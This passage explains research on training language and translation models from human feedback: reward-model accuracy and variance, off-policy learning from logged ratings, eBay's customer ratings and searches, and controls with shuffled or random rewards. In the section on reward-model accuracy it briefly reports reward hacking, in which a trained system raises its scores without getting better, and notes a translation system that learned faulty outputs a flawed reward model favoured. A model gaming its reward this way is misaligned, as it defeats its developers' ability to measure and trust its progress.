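*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison for chatbots. Three to five annotators rated each of two answers to a prompt on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers used these judgments to train reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large language model, and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

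| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, strength as a required gap | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, strength as a weight | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7% |

Ratings beat ordinary comparisons by 1.5 points, as in 2018, but the difference almost disappeared when training made good use of the strength of each preference. One way to use it is to demand that the gap between the two rewards be at least as large as the stated strength *m*. This can penalize correct predictions. If the annotators call an answer much better (*m* = 3) and the reward model already favours it by 1, the loss is still 2.13. The more successful method multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength:

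$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \hat{P}(y^{\text{better}} \succ y^{\text{worse}})$$

In the same case, this loss is 0.94. If the reward model favours the wrong answer by 1, the loss rises to 3.94. For a slight preference (*m* = 1), the losses are 0.31 and 1.31, so mistakes about large differences count for more. Wang and colleagues suggest that this weighting also limits the harm from annotation errors, because people are more likely to get the direction wrong when they see only a slight difference.

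The researchers concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. That seems about right, although they picked the best of several versions of each reward model by its score on RewardBench itself, so differences of a point or less may not mean much. Combining the two formats plausibly helped because comparisons capture preferences that ratings miss. Annotators consistently favoured one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. When the researchers derived comparisons from the ratings instead of using the annotators' real choices, the second stage of training brought no improvement.

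Wang and colleagues also found that removing noisy judgments helped. Their best pipeline used the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when they kept those pairs, and to 92.3% when they also used all the judgments. Filtering may have helped more here than in 2018 because each target averaged only a few people's judgments.

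For translation, a later result points in the opposite direction from the 2018 one, favoring pairs over regression. Tan and Monz turned human ratings of translations into pairs and trained a metric on them with a Bradley-Terry loss. They compared it with COMET-22-DA, which another group had built from the same language model but trained to predict ratings by regression. The new metric's agreement with people was about three points higher on which of two translation systems was better, and 0.9 points higher on individual translations.

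All the pairs came from ratings, and the training also used the size of the difference, so this result doesn't mean that people should compare translations instead of rating them. The two metrics may also have differed in other ways, since the researchers didn't train the older one themselves. Still, learning from differences might help because two translations of the same sentence share whatever makes it hard to translate or judge, and some of this cancels out when training uses only the gap between them.

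A model can also learn from comparisons without Bradley-Terry training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models on two chatbot datasets, where another reward model replaced human judges. The 2018 result therefore seems to come more from its particular data and training than from a general advantage of ratings.

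A bigger change since 2018 is that a reward model can now start from a model that already judges answers well. The 2018 reward model was a small network that had almost no information about translation quality before training, so it needed the 90,000 automatic scores. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could pick the better answer in 84% of RewardBench's pairs when prompted, before any reward training. Training it on about 6,800 human comparisons raised this to between 91.5% and 92.7%. The human judgments clearly helped, although part of the gain may come from using the model to produce a score instead of a written verdict. But 6,800 pairs, each judged by several annotators, is far more data than a few hundred ratings.

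### When does a more accurate reward model help?

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores, which affect how fast a system learns. The system described earlier translates "hielt" in "Ich hielt meinen üblichen Vortrag" as "held" half the time, "gave" 30% of the time and "thought" 20%.

| | "held" | "gave" | "thought" | Pairs in the right order | Average change for "gave" |
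|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3 of 3 | +0.066 |
| Reward model A | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 | +0.003 |
| Reward model B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 2 of 3 | +0.039 |

Reward model A is perfectly accurate, but its scores are so close together that training barely changes the system. Reward model B wrongly ranks "thought" above "held", yet training with it raises the probability of "gave" about fourteen times as fast as training with A.

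Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a theory in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the outputs the system is likely to produce. They prove that, however accurate the reward model is, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore multiplies this lower limit by ten.

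In the example, a larger learning rate would solve the problem. Razin and colleagues ruled out this fix in their experiments by putting all reward models on the same scale. A reward model with low variance may then separate good outputs from terrible ones, but it hardly distinguishes between the outputs the system actually produces.

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. One of the reward models was perfectly accurate, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11 because the researchers had deliberately squeezed them together. Pythia improved much more slowly with this model than with reward models whose scores had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, even though those models put only 59% to 66% of Pythia's own outputs in the right order.

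This experiment shows that accuracy isn't enough on its own, but accuracy may still matter, since few real reward models are both perfectly accurate and nearly flat. Training with less accurate reward models also stopped helping sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell. This is reward hacking, in which the system earns higher scores without getting better. Across the reward models, accuracy and variance together predicted the improvement after one pass through the data better than either did alone.

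Which outputs researchers use to measure accuracy also matters. A reward model trained only on other systems' answers judged 76% of pairs of such answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the system it was supposed to improve. One trained only on that system's own answers was right on 63% of pairs from other systems and 66% of pairs from that system, and it improved the system more. This favours collecting ratings of the system's own outputs, as bandit feedback does. It also means that a reward model can become less useful as the system changes. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one language model to another.

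Some of a reward model's mistakes can even help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre output that is much more common than the best one. "Held" is such an output, since it is slightly better than average and more common than "gave". If a reward model wrongly scored "held" 0.2 instead of 0.6, the average change for "gave" would rise from 0.066 to 0.126. Errors about outputs that the system almost never produces have little effect. The proofs assume a simplified system with one input and exact gradients.

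Shang and colleagues then trained each of four language models with thirteen reward models. They adjusted the accuracy measure to exclude mistakes that were harmless according to their theory. The adjusted measure was usually a better predictor than ordinary accuracy of how much the language models improved, but its correlation with the improvement was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

Other recent papers also report that accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between good reward models. *R-Align* (2026) found correlations between 0.22 and 0.38 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the trained system. But on one of the benchmarks, all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would produce a weak correlation even if accuracy mattered a great deal. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily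 lead to a better chatbot. Its smallest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, encouraged longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept answer length much more stable.

Noisy judgments can still do harm. *CleanRM* (2026) compares reward models trained on noisy preferences about safety with others whose training corrected for the noise. One chatbot scored 0.665 on a safety test with the uncorrected reward model, compared with 0.705 and 0.727 with two of the correction methods. Accuracy also matters more when developers use a reward model to pick the best of several finished outputs rather than to train the system. Razin and colleagues showed that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for picking outputs, since only the order of the scores affects which one is picked.

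## How can a model learn from a log in which nothing else was tried?

A log with one rated output per input shows how good that output was, but not whether another would have been better. A model can still learn from it if the ratings of one sentence carry over to other sentences, or if a reward model estimates scores for outputs that nobody saw. Both methods have produced gains, although the best-known result with real people relied heavily on the simpler method of imitating outputs that people had approved.

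### Why companies learn from logs

The REINFORCE procedure described earlier updates the model as soon as a rating arrives. Kreutzer and colleagues consider this too risky for a deployed system, because some users give hostile or unrepresentative feedback. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting abuse in 2016. Updating live also slows the service and leaves no time to test a new version before users see it. Companies therefore prefer to store each input, output and rating in a log and train on it later. Researchers call this off-policy or counterfactual learning, because the model being trained is not the one that chose the outputs. The system that chose them is called the logging policy.

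Companies also avoid showing users translations that their system ranks second-best. In the earlier example, every user would see "I held my usual talk", so even a million ratings would contain no direct information about "I gave my usual talk".

### Correcting for the old system's preferences

The problem is much easier if the old system chose its outputs with some randomness. Suppose it showed "held" 90% of the time and "gave" 10% of the time, and users rated them 0.6 and 0.8. A company wants to know how a new system would do that shows "gave" 90% of the time. The average rating in the log is 0.62, which is too low because "held" is overrepresented. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by weighting each rating by how much more often the new system would choose that output:

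$$\hat{V}_{\text{IPS}}(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

Here *R<sub>t</sub>* is the rating of the *t*-th output in the log, and μ(*y<sub>t</sub>*|*x<sub>t</sub>*) is its propensity, the probability that the old system chose it. Each rating of "held" gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and each rating of "gave" gets 0.9/0.1, or 9. With 90 ratings of "held" and 10 of "gave", the estimate is (90 × 0.6/9 + 10 × 0.8 × 9)/100 = 0.78, which equals the average rating the new system would get. Training can adjust θ to raise this estimate without any new ratings.

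The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a particular log. If "gave" happened to come up 12 times instead of 10, the estimate would be 0.92, higher than the rating of either translation. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* brings it back to 0.78. Swaminathan and Joachims proposed this correction for learning from logs in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015). It introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows, and it has become a standard tool, according to *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026).

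Neither version works if the old system always showed "held". The estimate for the new system would be 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, because "gave" never appears in the log and so contributes nothing. It would be 0.06 whether "gave" deserved a rating of 0.8 or zero. Training could raise the estimate only by making "held" more probable.

A company could solve this by occasionally showing something else, but how it chooses the alternatives matters. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends randomizing among plausible alternatives rather than picking completely at random. With 20 possible actions and a completely random choice 10% of the time, a log of 100,000 entries can be only as useful as about 1,000 entries for judging a new policy. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) likewise shows that mixing random choices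 into a production system can be safe but is not the most informative way to explore.

### Is learning without exploration impossible?

In *Exploration Scavenging*, Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) proved that a log can be useless for evaluating a new policy even if the old policy chose every action often. Suppose there are two equally common requests, A and B, and two replies. The old policy always gives reply 1 to A, which scores 0, and reply 2 to B, which scores 1. The new policy would swap the replies. The swapped replies might both score 0 or both score 1, and the log would look the same either way.

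Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) showed in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* that changes to a system over time can take the place of random choices. If a system always shows "held" on Monday and "gave" on Tuesday, the combined log is as good as one from a system that chose between them at random, provided the requests are similar on both days. But Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* that commercial translation systems don't change often enough for this.

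They suggest that translation has another source of variety, which they call implicit exploration. In the example with two requests, the ratings for A give no information about B. But sentences share words, and a system translates the same word differently in different contexts. It might translate "Ich hielt eine Rede" as "I gave a speech" and "Ich hielt meinen üblichen Vortrag" as "I held my usual talk". If users rate the first more highly, that is some evidence that "gave" suits talks too, although nobody has seen "I gave my usual talk". This argument adds the assumption that ratings carry over between sentences, so it doesn't contradict the proof. Implicit exploration doesn't help with words the system never uses.

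Evaluating a new system from a log in which nothing else was tried is still an open problem in other fields. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing methods for evaluating rankings, such as lists of search results, fail badly when the old system always produced the same ranking. It proposes using the randomness in users' clicks instead.

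### A log of two translations

The simplest way to train on such a log is to treat every propensity as 1. Lawrence and colleagues call this deterministic propensity matching:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DPM}}(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Suppose the log contains "I gave a speech", rated 0.9, and "I thought my usual talk", rated 0.1, as translations of two different German sentences. The model currently gives each translation a probability of 0.5. The table shows the slope of four objectives, which is how fast each rises as a translation's probability increases. Training raises the probability if the slope is positive and lowers it if negative.

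| Objective | Slope for the translation rated 0.9 | Slope for the translation rated 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | +0.45 | +0.05 |
| Reweighted | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| One-step-late | +0.90 | +0.10 |
| Plain with a baseline of 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

The plain objective is highest when both probabilities are 1, so training makes the bad translation more probable too, only more slowly. This happens with any rating above zero. Reweighting divides by the total probability of the logged outputs, as the self-normalized estimate did:

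$$\hat{V}_{\text{DPM+R}}(\pi_\theta) = \frac{\sum_{t} R_t\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

Raising both probabilities to 1 now leaves the value at 0.5. The slope for each translation is its rating minus the current value, divided by the total probability. Training therefore raises the probability of translations rated above the weighted average and lowers the probability of those rated below it.

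But reweighting can also fail, because its objective reaches its maximum of 0.9 as soon as "thought" has a probability of zero, even if "I gave a speech" has a probability of only 0.01. If the log also contained a translation rated 0.8, its probability would have to fall to zero too. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) proved that both objectives can fail in these ways, with or without randomness in the log. They note that developers can stop training before that happens, but can't control which outputs gain the probability that the logged ones lose, and some of those outputs may be worse.

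Reweighting is also impractical for neural networks, which train on small batches of examples, because the denominator requires the probability of every output in the log. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, therefore calculated the denominator only occasionally, using the model's earlier parameters θ′. For a batch of *B* examples, the one-step-late objective is

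$$\hat{V}_{\text{OSL}}(\pi_\theta) = \frac{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} R_b\, \pi_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\theta'}(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

Lawrence and Riezler write that this keeps all the desired properties of reweighting, but it seems to lose the most important one, which is making outputs compete. The denominator is fixed during an update, so each slope is the plain slope multiplied by a constant, here 2. Both slopes are positive again, and the bad translation still gains probability. *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke, 2018) offers another way to train deep networks on logs in small batches.

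Subtracting a baseline such as the average rating does make the translations compete, and it works with small batches:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{B}}(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (R_t - b)\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$$

In REINFORCE, a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only because the model draws the outputs itself. With a fixed log, the baseline changes the training objective, in this example from raising both probabilities to raising one and lowering the other. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) makes a similar point about recent training methods.

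In the formula above, a negative value pushes down an output's probability, and the push fades as that probability approaches zero. Many methods use the logarithm of the probability instead, so the push never fades. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that this can eventually ruin a language model. The paper says that stopping training early or penalizing distance from the old system helps, but only by partly ignoring the bad outputs, which limits how much the model can learn from them.

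### Scoring outputs that nobody saw

None of these objectives can identify a better translation that isn't in the log. The doubly robust objective adds a reward model *r̂*, trained on the log, which scores other outputs too:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}}(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\big(R_t - \hat{r}(x_t, y_t)\big)\, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t) + \sum_{y} \hat{r}(x_t, y)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x_t)\Big]$$

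Suppose the reward model predicts 0.3 for "I thought my usual talk" and 0.7 for "I gave my usual talk". The first term replaces the prediction for "thought" with its actual rating of 0.1, since (0.1 − 0.3) + 0.3 = 0.1. The prediction for "gave" stays at 0.7, so training moves probability from "thought" to "gave". But the log can't correct the prediction for "gave" if it is wrong.

Lawrence and colleagues tested a version of this in 2017. They had statistical translation systems translate 122,000 sentences from TED talks and 30,000 from news, logged only the most probable translation of each, and simulated its rating with sentence-level BLEU.

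| | TED talks, German to English | News, French to English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU before training | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Reweighting | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| Reweighting and a reward model | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| The same, with scaled predictions | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Training on references | +2.82 | +2.81 |

The last method with a reward model multiplies that model's predictions by a number chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. It achieved 72% of the gain from references on TED talks and 40% on news. The reward model was crude, with predictions for single TED sentences off by 15 BLEU points on average, though its errors largely cancelled across sentences.

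Lawrence and colleagues also repeated the experiment with randomly sampled translations, and the best gain on TED talks was 2.09 points, hardly more than without exploration. They concluded that logging only the most probable output is acceptable. That may be true for their systems, which had 12 adjustable weights for TED talks and 14 for news. Every rated sentence provides information about the same few weights, so ratings carry over easily to other sentences. A neural system has millions of parameters, so ratings may not carry over as well. The ratings in the experiment also contained no human noise.

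### Asking people about a database query

In their 2018 study, Lawrence and Riezler collected feedback from real people on a different task. Their system translated English questions into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public map database. Ratings for this task, called semantic parsing, are hard to get because most people can't read the query and often can't check the answer either. For example, the database lists 951 hotels in Paris, and nobody would count them to judge the answer to "How many hotels are there in Paris?"

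The researchers therefore wrote a program that turns each query into a short list of statements, such as that the town is Paris. Users marked each statement "Yes" or "No". Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, describe the eight types of statement:

- the town
- the reference point
- the kind of place the user is looking for
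- the type of question, such as how many or where
- whether the place should be nearby
- whether the user wants only the closest one
- the maximum distance
- the compass direction

The program includes a statement only if the query contains the corresponding element. The user can hover over a database label to see its definition, for example that "amenity: parking" means a place for parking cars. After the user submits the form, a script assigns each answer to the query tokens that produced the statement.

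Nine people judged 995 queries, and only one person saw each query. They took 16.4 seconds per query on average, and less than ten seconds on 728 of them. The whole log took about four and a half hours. They approved every statement in 531 queries.

The researchers compared several ways to train on these judgments. The obvious one was to treat the 531 fully approved queries as correct answers and imitate them. To learn from partly correct queries as well, they gave each token *j* its own reward:

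$$\hat{V}_{\text{T}}(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j} R_{t,j}\, \log \pi_\theta(y_{t,j} \mid y_{t,<j}, x_t)$$

They also simulated feedback for a larger log of 22,765 queries by comparing each with the correct query. The table shows the gain in F1, which measures how often the database returned the right answer. The parser started with an F1 of 57.45 out of 100 after training on 2,000 correct examples.

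| Training | 995 queries, human feedback | 22,765 queries, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating fully approved queries | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| Plain objective | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| One-step-late | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Token rewards | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Token rewards, one-step-late | +0.99 | +6.96 |

The best method was significantly better than imitating approved queries, both in simulation and with human feedback. But imitation alone achieved 83% of the best method's gain in simulation and about a third of it with human feedback. (The paper's text gives the best method's simulated gain as 7.45, which doesn't match the table of results.)

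The other methods are also closer to imitation than they appear from their formulas. A rejected query or token has a reward of 0, so it drops out of the plain, one-step-late and token objectives. Training therefore doesn't reinforce poorly rated outputs, but it never directly discourages mistakes either. The plain objective uses the same 531 queries as imitation and differs only in giving more weight to those to which the parser already assigns a high probability. Token rewards amount to imitating the approved parts of every query, so the parser can also learn from the correct parts of the other 464.

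The one-step-late method significantly improved on the plain objective in the simulation but made no difference with human feedback. Its effect on token rewards was not significant in either case. This fits the view that the method changes only the size of the updates.

### Did it work because people could check the statements?

Asking users whether statements about a query are true or false avoids several problems with star ratings. Users don't have to decide how many stars to deduct for a wrong town, and harsh and generous users should give the same answer. The answers also show where the error is, which makes credit assignment easier. If every statement about a query is true, the query is probably worth imitating, whereas a four-star translation may still contain an error.

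The study doesn't test this explanation, because nobody rated the same queries with stars. In the simulation, rewarding tokens worked significantly better than rewarding whole queries, so locating the errors seems to help. With human feedback, the best token method scored 0.4 points higher than the plain objective, but the difference was not significant.

It's also unclear how accurate the users were. Only one person judged each query, so there is no measure of agreement. Users fully approved 53% of the queries, while only 46% of the queries in the larger log exactly matched the correct query. The gap is too large to be due to chance if the 995 queries were typical of that log. Users may have missed some errors, or correctly approved queries that were worded differently but meant the same thing.

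The task was also unusually favourable. The researchers generated most of the questions from templates, with 30 cities and a list of common expressions, so the same elements recurred often and feedback on one query helped with many others. About 90% of the test errors fixed by training with human feedback were wrong database labels. For example, given "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance", the parser searched for retail land before this training and for florists afterwards.

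Lawrence and Riezler suggest adding the form to a live system. If a user rejected a statement, the system could show its next most probable query that doesn't contain it. This would also add some exploration to the log, since users could judge a second query for the same question.

The approach may be harder to apply to translation. People who ask about hotels in Paris know what they meant, so they can check whether the system understood them. A translation service could ask "Is anything missing?" to catch the omission in "Find out how you would survive." But only someone who can read the German could answer, and many people use a translation service because they can't read the original.

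## What happened when a shop's translation system learned from its customers?

In a 2018 study by Kreutzer and colleagues, a translation system learned nothing measurable from the star ratings that eBay's customers gave to machine-translated product titles. The system gained six BLEU points by imitating the rated translations, but it gained about as much when the researchers ignored the stars. Customers' searches were more useful because they showed which Spanish words shoppers use for the things they want to buy. The researchers could separate these effects because they also trained the system on meaningless feedback. The same check has since cast doubt on some striking results in training language models.

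### Customers against experts

Spanish-speaking customers who opened a product page saw the seller's English title machine-translated into Spanish. When they moved the mouse over the title, the original appeared with an instruction to rate the translation out of five stars. Kreutzer and colleagues used about 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, which the researchers averaged. The paper reports that half of the titles had five stars, but by its own counts the share was 58% (40,064 titles).

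The researchers had three bilingual annotators rate a balanced sample of 1,000 titles to find out whether customers' stars reflected translation quality. Unlike the customers, these experts worked from written instructions. A translation needed all the information in the original to get four stars, and it also had to be fluent to get five.

The experts barely agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa was 0.12). Kappa ignores the size of a disagreement, so this figure isn't comparable with the students' alpha of 0.23 in the other 2018 study. The correlation between the experts' average ratings and the customers' was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

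Noise alone probably doesn't explain this. Suppose a single rating, from an expert or a customer, had a reliability of only 0.12, so that the average of three experts had a reliability of 0.29. If customers and experts were judging the same thing, their ratings should still have correlated at about 0.19, and with 1,000 titles, chance would typically shift that by only 0.03. The customers' stars therefore seem to have measured something other than what the experts were rating, which is a problem of validity.

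Kreutzer and colleagues note that customers may have been rating the product, its picture or their experience of the purchase instead of the translation, and that some may have given low ratings out of malice. Those who did rate the translation may have used different criteria, such as accuracy or readability. Most of the English titles were strings of keywords, so a faithful translation could look bad.

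Three more annotators then said whether they agreed with each of 2,000 customer ratings. They agreed with 42.3%, mostly the high ones, and tended to reject the low ones. If each number of stars was equally common in the sample, accepting every four- and five-star rating and rejecting the rest would have meant agreeing with 40%. These annotators agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.45), but they had only two answers to choose from.

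The customers may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the experts. One seller offered bean seeds in three colours, "YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP". The translation turned the last two into "púrpura y verde Top Crop King", which moves "King" from the purple bean to the green one and could mislead a buyer looking for Purple King beans. Customers gave the translation one star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66.

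Customers and experts did agree about the translated title of a car charger, which customers rated 4.56 stars on average and experts 4.33. But the translation left out "Universal 4in1 Dual USB", and the experts' instructions allowed at most three stars if any information was missing. As with "Find out how you would survive", people seem to have overlooked the omission.

### Six points of BLEU without the stars

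Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to improve a system trained on 2.7 million sentences of public text, including parliamentary debates and film subtitles, but no product titles. The rated translations came from a different system, the one eBay was using on its website. They tried several ways of learning from these rated translations and tested the results on 1,000 new titles.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
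| None | 28.38 |
| Off-policy learning from the stars | 28.19 |
| Off-policy learning from shuffled stars | 28.19 |
| Off-policy learning with a reward model | 28.41 |
| Imitating all rated translations | 34.47 |
| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random subset of the same size | 34.16 |

The first method used an off-policy objective like those in the previous section, with the average rating as a baseline. The researchers also trained a version with the ratings randomly reassigned among the translations. Training on the real ratings worked no better than training on the shuffled ones, and neither improved the system.

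The method itself can work. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the stars with sentence-level BLEU scores for about 62,000 titles, the same objective raised BLEU from 28.38 to 30.19. Training on shuffled scores gave 28.20. The two experiments aren't perfectly comparable, because the simulated scores had no noise and were for the system's own translations rather than another system's. Still, the simulation makes it likely that the problem was the star ratings.

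Adding a reward model made the translations worse. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with the customers' ratings of other titles, compared with 0.88 when it learned to predict simulated scores. Training the system with it raised the predicted rating of the translations by 1.49 points, but TER rose from 57.6 to 64.3, so the translations needed more editing. The reward model gave high scores to translations with serious faults, and the system learned to produce such translations.

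Imitation worked much better. The researchers treated the logged translations as references. In the version shown in the table, they also had the system produce its own translations and rewarded those that resembled the logged one. Without this step, the system reached 31.98 BLEU by imitating all the rated translations.

Training only on titles with five-star ratings raised the score by six points, but this is weak evidence that the system learned from customers' ratings. A random subset of the same size did almost as well, and the difference of 0.19 points was not significant. Training on every title, including those with one star, gave the highest score.

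This comparison doesn't prove that the stars contained no information. Even accurate ratings might not have helped much as a filter, because 55% of the titles in the random subset already had five stars and many of the low-rated titles probably had decent translations. The shuffled stars and the correlation with the experts are stronger evidence against the ratings.

Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that the gain came mostly from exposure to product titles translated by eBay's system. That system was already adapted to this kind of text, so the new one learned to translate titles by copying it. The quality of the copied translations seems to have been essential. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer trained a system to imitate its own translations of unfamiliar text, it gained at most 0.1 BLEU, so seeing new sentences isn't enough.

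Subtracting the average rating explains why shuffled stars had no such benefit. Training on shuffled stars pushed the system towards translations that happened to get an above-average rating and away from the others. These pushes roughly cancelled, which removed the benefit of imitation.

A six-point gain from imitating eBay's production system is less useful to eBay than it sounds, because eBay already has that system. The paper doesn't report that system's BLEU score, so it's unclear whether the new one was any better.

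### What shoppers typed and clicked

The second part of the study used customers' searches. A customer typed a query in Spanish, and eBay translated it into English, looked for matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. When the customer clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the query. The researchers removed cases where the query was the same in both languages, or where more than 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. That left 164,065 clicked titles, 15% of the original data.

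They assumed that customers who search for something want to find it, and are likely to be satisfied with a title that contains their own words. The score for a translation was therefore its query recall:

$$\text{recall}(y, q) = \frac{\text{number of words in query } q \text{ that occur in title } y}{\text{number of words in query } q}$$

The paper's formula for recall divides by the length of the title, but its worked example divides by the length of the query, as the name "recall" implies. In the example, a customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock). The translated title contained "bicicleta" but rendered "lock" as "bloqueo" and "cerradura", so its recall was 0.5. *Candado* means a padlock, while *cerradura* usually means a door lock.

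Filtering by this score helped as little as the stars had. Imitating only the titles with perfect recall gave 34.17 BLEU, compared with 34.13 for a random subset of the same size. The researchers then used the queries to reward individual words. The system produced its own translations and received a reward for each word that matched a query word or was spelled almost the same. They combined this with imitation because the system would otherwise have learned to produce only query words.

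| | Query recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 28.38 |
| Imitating clicked titles | 63.2% | 34.39 |
| Imitation and word rewards | 68.1% | 34.52 |
| eBay's system | 65.3% | – |

Recall rose by 22 points. (The figure in the paper's text is 12, which doesn't match its table.) Imitation accounts for 17 of those points and word rewards for the other five. The two trained systems have almost the same BLEU score, although TER improved by one point with word rewards.

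The last five points are the study's best evidence that a system learned from customers. With them, the system scored higher than eBay's own, whose translations it was imitating, and imitation alone is unlikely to achieve that.

The system learned mostly vocabulary. For a drill attachment, it had originally written "perforadora" and "adjuntos", the word for email attachments. After training with word rewards, it wrote "taladro" and "accesorio", as one of the reference translations did. It also learned to use "brochas" for make-up brushes, which it had previously translated as "galletas", or biscuits.

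But a reward for matching the query doesn't penalize other mistakes. In the title with the brushes, the trained system translated "foundation" as "fundación" (a charitable foundation), where eBay's system had correctly used "base". In a title for men's and women's shoe boxes, the trained system learned to use the customers' word "para" (for) but omitted the mention of women.

The word rewards came from what shoppers typed, and the clicks only determined which titles the researchers paired with each query. A click might have shown that a title was relevant, but the same method could have used unclicked titles from the search results. The researchers didn't compare the two, so it isn't clear that the clicks helped. They also didn't test whether shoppers found or bought more with the new translations.

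### Controls with meaningless feedback

Without the random controls, the eBay results would have supported a very different conclusion, because improvement after training on feedback is evidence that a model learned from it only if meaningless feedback doesn't produce the same improvement.

Each control rules out a different explanation. Shuffling the ratings keeps their average and spread but breaks their link to the translations. A random subset shows how much the system gains just from training on that many examples. A constant reward shows what happens when a model reinforces whatever it already produces.

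In the translation experiment described earlier, Choshen and colleagues got almost the same improvement from a constant reward as from informative ones. They attributed this to the "peakiness effect", in which likely words gain probability regardless of the reward. In their simulation, a single update with a constant reward usually raised the combined probability of the ten likeliest words, even though the average change in the model's parameters was zero.

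They had another reason to doubt that their system was learning from the scores. Subtracting a baseline, which should make learning faster, stopped it from improving at all.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that peakiness can't be the whole explanation. When they adapted a system to unfamiliar text, a constant reward made it more peaked than informative rewards did, but didn't noticeably improve its translations. Rescaling the rewards so that some were negative improved BLEU without making the system more peaked. Results from the constant-reward control differed between experiments, which is a good reason to run it each time.

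### Random rewards for mathematics

The most surprising results from training on meaningless feedback come from mathematics. Developers often train language models on problems with known answers, using a program that rewards a correct final answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. A common method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

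In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program with a coin toss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, started at 49.4% accuracy on a set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Rewarding the model only for matching selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

The model can't have learned which answers were right from random rewards, so it must already have had the ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Its accuracy was 61% on answers with code and 28% on the others. With random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

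The effect depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly failed to improve with random rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing training methods on several kinds of model.

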